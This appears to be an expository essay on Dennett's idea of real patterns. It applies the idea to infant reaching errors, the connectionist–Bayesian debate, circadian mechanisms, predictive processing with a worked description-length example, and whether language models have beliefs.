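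The rival explanation is that the error comes from how babies plan a reach. Seeing the toy hidden on the left prompts a plan to reach there, but the plan fades during the delay, while the memory of earlier reaches pulls the arm to the right. The model correctly predicted that babies would sometimes make the error when there was no toy, and that the error would disappear if a change of posture made the new reach very different from the old ones. McClelland and colleagues add that experimenters can make the error come and go by changing the delay, the number of earlier reaches, or how eye-catching the lids are.

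To save Piaget's explanation, one would have to say that a baby's beliefs about objects depend on its posture, which makes the interpretation longer without improving it. On Dennett's criterion, the belief is a poor pattern here, so the criterion can rule out ascriptions of belief that sound natural. The failure concerns only one supposed belief and one kind of behaviour, so it doesn't follow that babies have no beliefs.

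Each side thinks the other has misdescribed it. McClelland and colleagues deny that they work only from the bottom up. They say they want theories that cover all the levels at once, because a researcher who starts with the wrong problem will study it in vain. They also complain that any pattern of behaviour fits some account of what is rational. Griffiths and colleagues answer that researchers can get low-level mechanisms wrong too, and that most connectionist networks are vastly simpler than real neurons. They do not claim that the brain contains explicit trees or applies the rules of probability step by step. For example, they describe an ordinary connectionist network as searching an infinite set of possible functions for a probable one. That description is correct even though the network only adjusts its connections and never lists or scores the functions.

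Dennett's mild realism implies that much of this disagreement is unnecessary. On this view, a tree is a real pattern if it makes people's judgements easier to describe and predict, even if nothing in the brain is tree-shaped. So a mild realist can accept that the tree has no basis in the underlying processes without concluding that it is a fiction. McClelland (2015) comes close to fictionalism when he allows that it is often useful to describe language "as if" it consisted of units and rules, but only as an approximate summary. For Dennett, an approximate summary that keeps giving good predictions describes something real. McClelland's own example of the gas laws, simple regularities in the complicated behaviour of molecules, suggests the same.

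Under mild realism, it still matters what the tree is supposed to be a pattern in. The experiment supports a tree in people's judgements about mammals. McClelland and colleagues point out that a tree misses something in the properties of the animals themselves, because predatory birds, fish and mammals share features that cut across its branches. Both patterns can be real, as the bulge and the hills in the surface of the sea are. The claim that the tree is also a pattern in what neurons do needs evidence from neurons. Griffiths and colleagues admit that little is known about this, and call it the biggest challenge for theoretical neuroscience.

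The tree would lose its claim if a network trained only on the animals' features predicted people's answers better and a researcher could get those predictions as easily. If the network predicted slightly better but was much harder to use, the tree and the network would be related in the same way as Brown's and Jones's patterns. Which group has the better research strategy is a separate question that only results can settle.

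### Patterns inside a mechanism

Biologists usually explain something by finding a mechanism, a set of interacting parts. Philosophers have argued about whether the core of such an explanation is the description of what the parts do or the general laws they obey. Burnston (2016), in *Real Patterns in Biological Explanation*, thinks both sides overlook patterns, by which he means relationships between quantities in a mechanism, over time or across conditions. To explain something, biologists often have to describe such a relationship as well as what the parts do.

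The body's daily clock is a good example from the brain. The suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small group of cells above the point where the optic nerves cross, keeps the body on a cycle of about 24 hours. Many of these cells can keep time alone, but each does so at its own rate and rather unreliably. Bechtel, in *Mechanists Must be Holists Too*, describes research showing that stable rhythms depend on how the cells synchronise. Explaining these rhythms therefore requires describing how the cells' cycles line up, as well as the proteins in each cell and what they do.

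Jet lag depends on a pattern of the same sort. The clocks in the brain and in organs such as the liver normally keep a fixed time difference, with the liver some hours behind. After a flight across several time zones, they adjust at different speeds, so the difference changes for some days. The relationship between the clocks explains more about the traveller's state than the time on either clock does.

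Burnston's main claim is that a pattern can play this explanatory role whatever its scope. The explanation of one animal's jet lag doesn't depend on whether the same distance between clocks holds in other species, or even in other members of its own. A law, by contrast, is supposed to hold widely. Burnston's claim is in some tension with Ladyman and Ross, who require a real pattern to support predictions about many unobserved cases. The two views are compatible if the cases can all come from the same mechanism, such as one mouse's clocks on later days.

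Unlike beliefs as Dennett describes them, Burnston's patterns are also in the working of the mechanism itself, so connecting the levels poses no puzzle. That makes them easier to test. If separated cells kept time as steadily as connected ones, synchronisation would not explain the stable rhythm. If travellers felt just as bad when their clocks stayed the usual distance apart, that distance would not explain jet lag.

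### Brains that compress their data

So far scientists have been looking for patterns in people. Gładziejewski argues that people's brains are themselves in the business of finding patterns, and that this is how the everyday world of doors, cats and selves comes to look as it does. He writes the combined length of a pattern and its corrections as a formula:

total length = L(M) + L(D|M)

Here M is the model, D is the data, and L(D|M) is the length of the data when encoded using the model. The shortest possible program is uncomputable, so no brain could be looking for it, but researchers can compute or approximate the total length once they have chosen a set of possible models and a code.

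Length is related to probability because the most efficient code gives shorter names to more likely things. Something with probability P gets a name of about −log₂ P bits, so the total length is −log₂ P(M) − log₂ P(D|M). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a model given the data is proportional to P(M) × P(D|M), so the model with the shortest total length is also the most probable.

Suppose that, before seeing the 16-digit string 0111011101010111, an observer thinks it equally likely that the digits are coin tosses or that someone has written a block of four digits four times, with a one-in-sixteen chance of error in each digit. The coin-toss hypothesis then has a probability of 1/2 and takes 1 bit to encode. The sixteen possible blocks share the other half equally, so each has a probability of 1/32 and takes 5 bits.

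| Model | Wrong digits | L(M) in bits | L(D\|M) in bits | Total in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin tosses | – | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 0101, four times | 3 | 5 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| 0111, four times | 1 | 5 | 5.4 | 10.4 |

An error takes 4 bits to encode, because its probability is 1/16, and a correct digit takes only about 0.09. The block 0111 needs 6.6 fewer bits than coin tosses, which makes it about 97 times as probable (2 to the power of 6.6). After considering every possible block, the observer should be about 98.5 per cent sure of 0111. The observer should also treat the eleventh digit, the only surprising one, as an error.

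Engineers use that last fact in a method of compression called predictive coding. The sender and receiver both predict the signal, and the sender transmits only the errors in the prediction. Many neuroscientists think the brain works in a similar way. According to predictive processing, a theory that Dennett endorsed late in his career, the upper levels of the brain send predictions down and the lower levels send back the errors.

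A brain could not compare all the possible causes of what it sees one at a time, as the table does. The theory says that it keeps a provisional set of probabilities, Q, for the various causes and adjusts them to reduce a quantity called variational free energy:

F = Σ Q(M) log₂ [Q(M) / P(M, D)]

The sum runs over all the models, and P(M, D) is the probability of the model and the data together. F equals −log₂ P(D) plus a measure of how far Q is from the correct probabilities. That measure is never negative, so reducing F as far as possible makes Q correct. F also equals the sum of two parts that correspond to L(M) and L(D|M). The first measures how far Q has moved from the observer's original assumptions, and the second measures how badly Q fits the data. In the example, an observer who was certain of 0111 would have an F of 10.4 bits, the sum of the 5 and 5.4 in the table. The lowest possible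 F is about 0.02 bits less.

All of this is mathematics. The link between length and probability depends on an efficient code, and the numbers depend on the observer's initial assumptions, but given those things nobody can reasonably dispute the results. Several other steps are claims about brains that could turn out to be false:

- The connections that run from higher to lower areas of the brain contain a model of what causes its sensory signals.
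- The brain changes this model in ways that reduce F, at least roughly.
- Its codes are close to efficient. Gładziejewski calls this an open question, and thinks that his main idea would survive without it.

Some researchers accept the mathematics but treat it only as a useful way to model the brain. Gładziejewski prefers to take it literally, and says he assumes this without arguing for it.

If the empirical claims are true, then perception extracts real patterns from sensory data. The stream of signals from the eyes, ears and skin corresponds to the cells in the Game of Life, and a cat to something like a glider. The movement of the cat's paws helps to predict the movement of its body and tail, so treating them as one thing makes the signals easier to predict. Treating the cat's whiskers, a pizza crust and the dust on a cupboard as one thing has no such benefit. Gładziejewski treats the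 self in the same way, as the brain's most economical explanation of signals that its own body produces, such as the feel of a keyboard or regular hunger from skipping breakfast. People who think that a self must be a lasting substance will say that this leaves no self at all, but he thinks they disagree with him mainly about what should be called a self.

Gładziejewski accepts an odd consequence of this view. Because the patterns are in the signals, whatever produces them, a brain in a vat that received exactly the same signals as a normal brain would find the same patterns, and the doors in its virtual world would be as real as ordinary doors. Dennett's patterns, by contrast, were in the behaviour of people and gliders, where anyone could look for them. Ladyman's requirement that a pattern show up in several independent kinds of data would help Gładziejewski somewhat, since touching a door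 confirms what we see, but the vat could supply matching signals for touch as well.

It is hard to say what would refute the view, because McClelland and colleagues' complaint about rational models applies to it too. With enough freedom to choose the initial assumptions, one can describe almost any perception as the most probable one. The theory's claims about the brain's wiring are easier to refute. If signals from higher areas carried no predictions, or if unexpected events produced no larger an error signal than expected ones, Gładziejewski's account would lose its mechanism, and he could say only that people perceive as if their brains were extracting patterns.

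### Do language models have beliefs?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from enormous amounts of text. Gładziejewski mentions such models as an example of compression, since their connection strengths are a much shorter version of the text they learned from. These models have also revived the argument about rules. According to the University of Arizona, the 2026 collection on real patterns considers whether large neural networks could genuinely understand anything.

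Most of the recent papers are about language, not belief. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) think language models cannot replace theories of linguistic structure, but do show that a system can learn a language from use without built-in rules. This is close to what McClelland hoped to show with verbs. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) reply that the models are useless for linguistics. In their view, human language is a system inside the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, needs little input to develop, and easily tells real languages from impossible ones, whereas language models need vast amounts of data and deal only with strings of words. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their response to 25 commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026)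 reject the idea that a model trained on strings cannot be competent in a language.

Researchers can test the point about impossible languages, which repeats Pinker and Prince's complaint that the 1986 network could learn to say words backwards. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on versions of English with unnatural word orders and grammatical rules, and the models learned these less well than ordinary English. So at least some of the difference between possible and impossible languages is reflected in how well such networks learn them.

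Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, take a position that fits Ladyman's earlier work on patterns. They think language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language because they capture its modal structure, meaning what is and is not possible in it, and that they can do this without revealing all the causes or mechanisms of human language. If they are right, the models have captured a real pattern in language even if Bolhuis and colleagues are correct that people produce it quite differently.

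On Dennett's view, whether a language model has beliefs depends on the model's own behaviour, because beliefs are, as Wallace puts it, real patterns in a system's "behavioral dispositions". Suppose an assistant built on a language model reads in a timetable that the train to Exeter leaves at 12.03. If it believes this, it should give the right time however someone asks, order a taxi that arrives early enough, warn its user about a lunch at noon, and change all of these plans when it learns that the train now leaves at 11.40. If it does all this reliably, we can predict many different actions from the belief, which we could not do from "it thinks it should get its queen out early". Dennett's view would then make it hard to deny that the assistant has the belief. The assistant would also seem to meet Cummins's conditions, because it reasons from the departure time and revises it in the light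 of evidence.

Facts that a model learned in training are a harder case for Cummins. A model may know that Paris is the capital of France without containing anything like a stored sentence to that effect. In this respect the fact is like the chess program's habit of getting its queen out early, but the model can also reason from the fact, as a belief requires. Cummins's distinction between rules that a machine executes and facts that it represents was clear for the programs of 1986, but it is much less clear for a network in which the same connections do both jobs.

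It would be wrong to credit the model with the belief if it gave a different departure time whenever someone reworded the question, or said the train left at 12.03 and ordered the taxi for 12.30. Each such lapse needs its own correction, and with enough corrections, attributing the belief no longer shortens the description of the model's behavior. A language model can also write in the voice of someone who thinks the train leaves at noon. Its answers may then follow a very good pattern, but the pattern belongs to the character and lasts only until the role ends. An interpreter would have to find out which beliefs stay the same across roles before crediting them to the model.

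The model may also only be repeating what people have written about trains, in which case the pattern would come from their beliefs. A simple check is to test it on a made-up timetable that appears in no training text. This test does not answer Stich's worry about the organic puppets, because no test of behaviour will satisfy someone who thinks that believing depends on having the right kind of insides. Millhouse's criterion gives the insides some weight, since it favours the interpretation that is simplest to state in terms of the system's physical states. To apply it to a language model, researchers would have to find the states that stand for a given belief and check that they are the same ones each time the belief affects what the model does.
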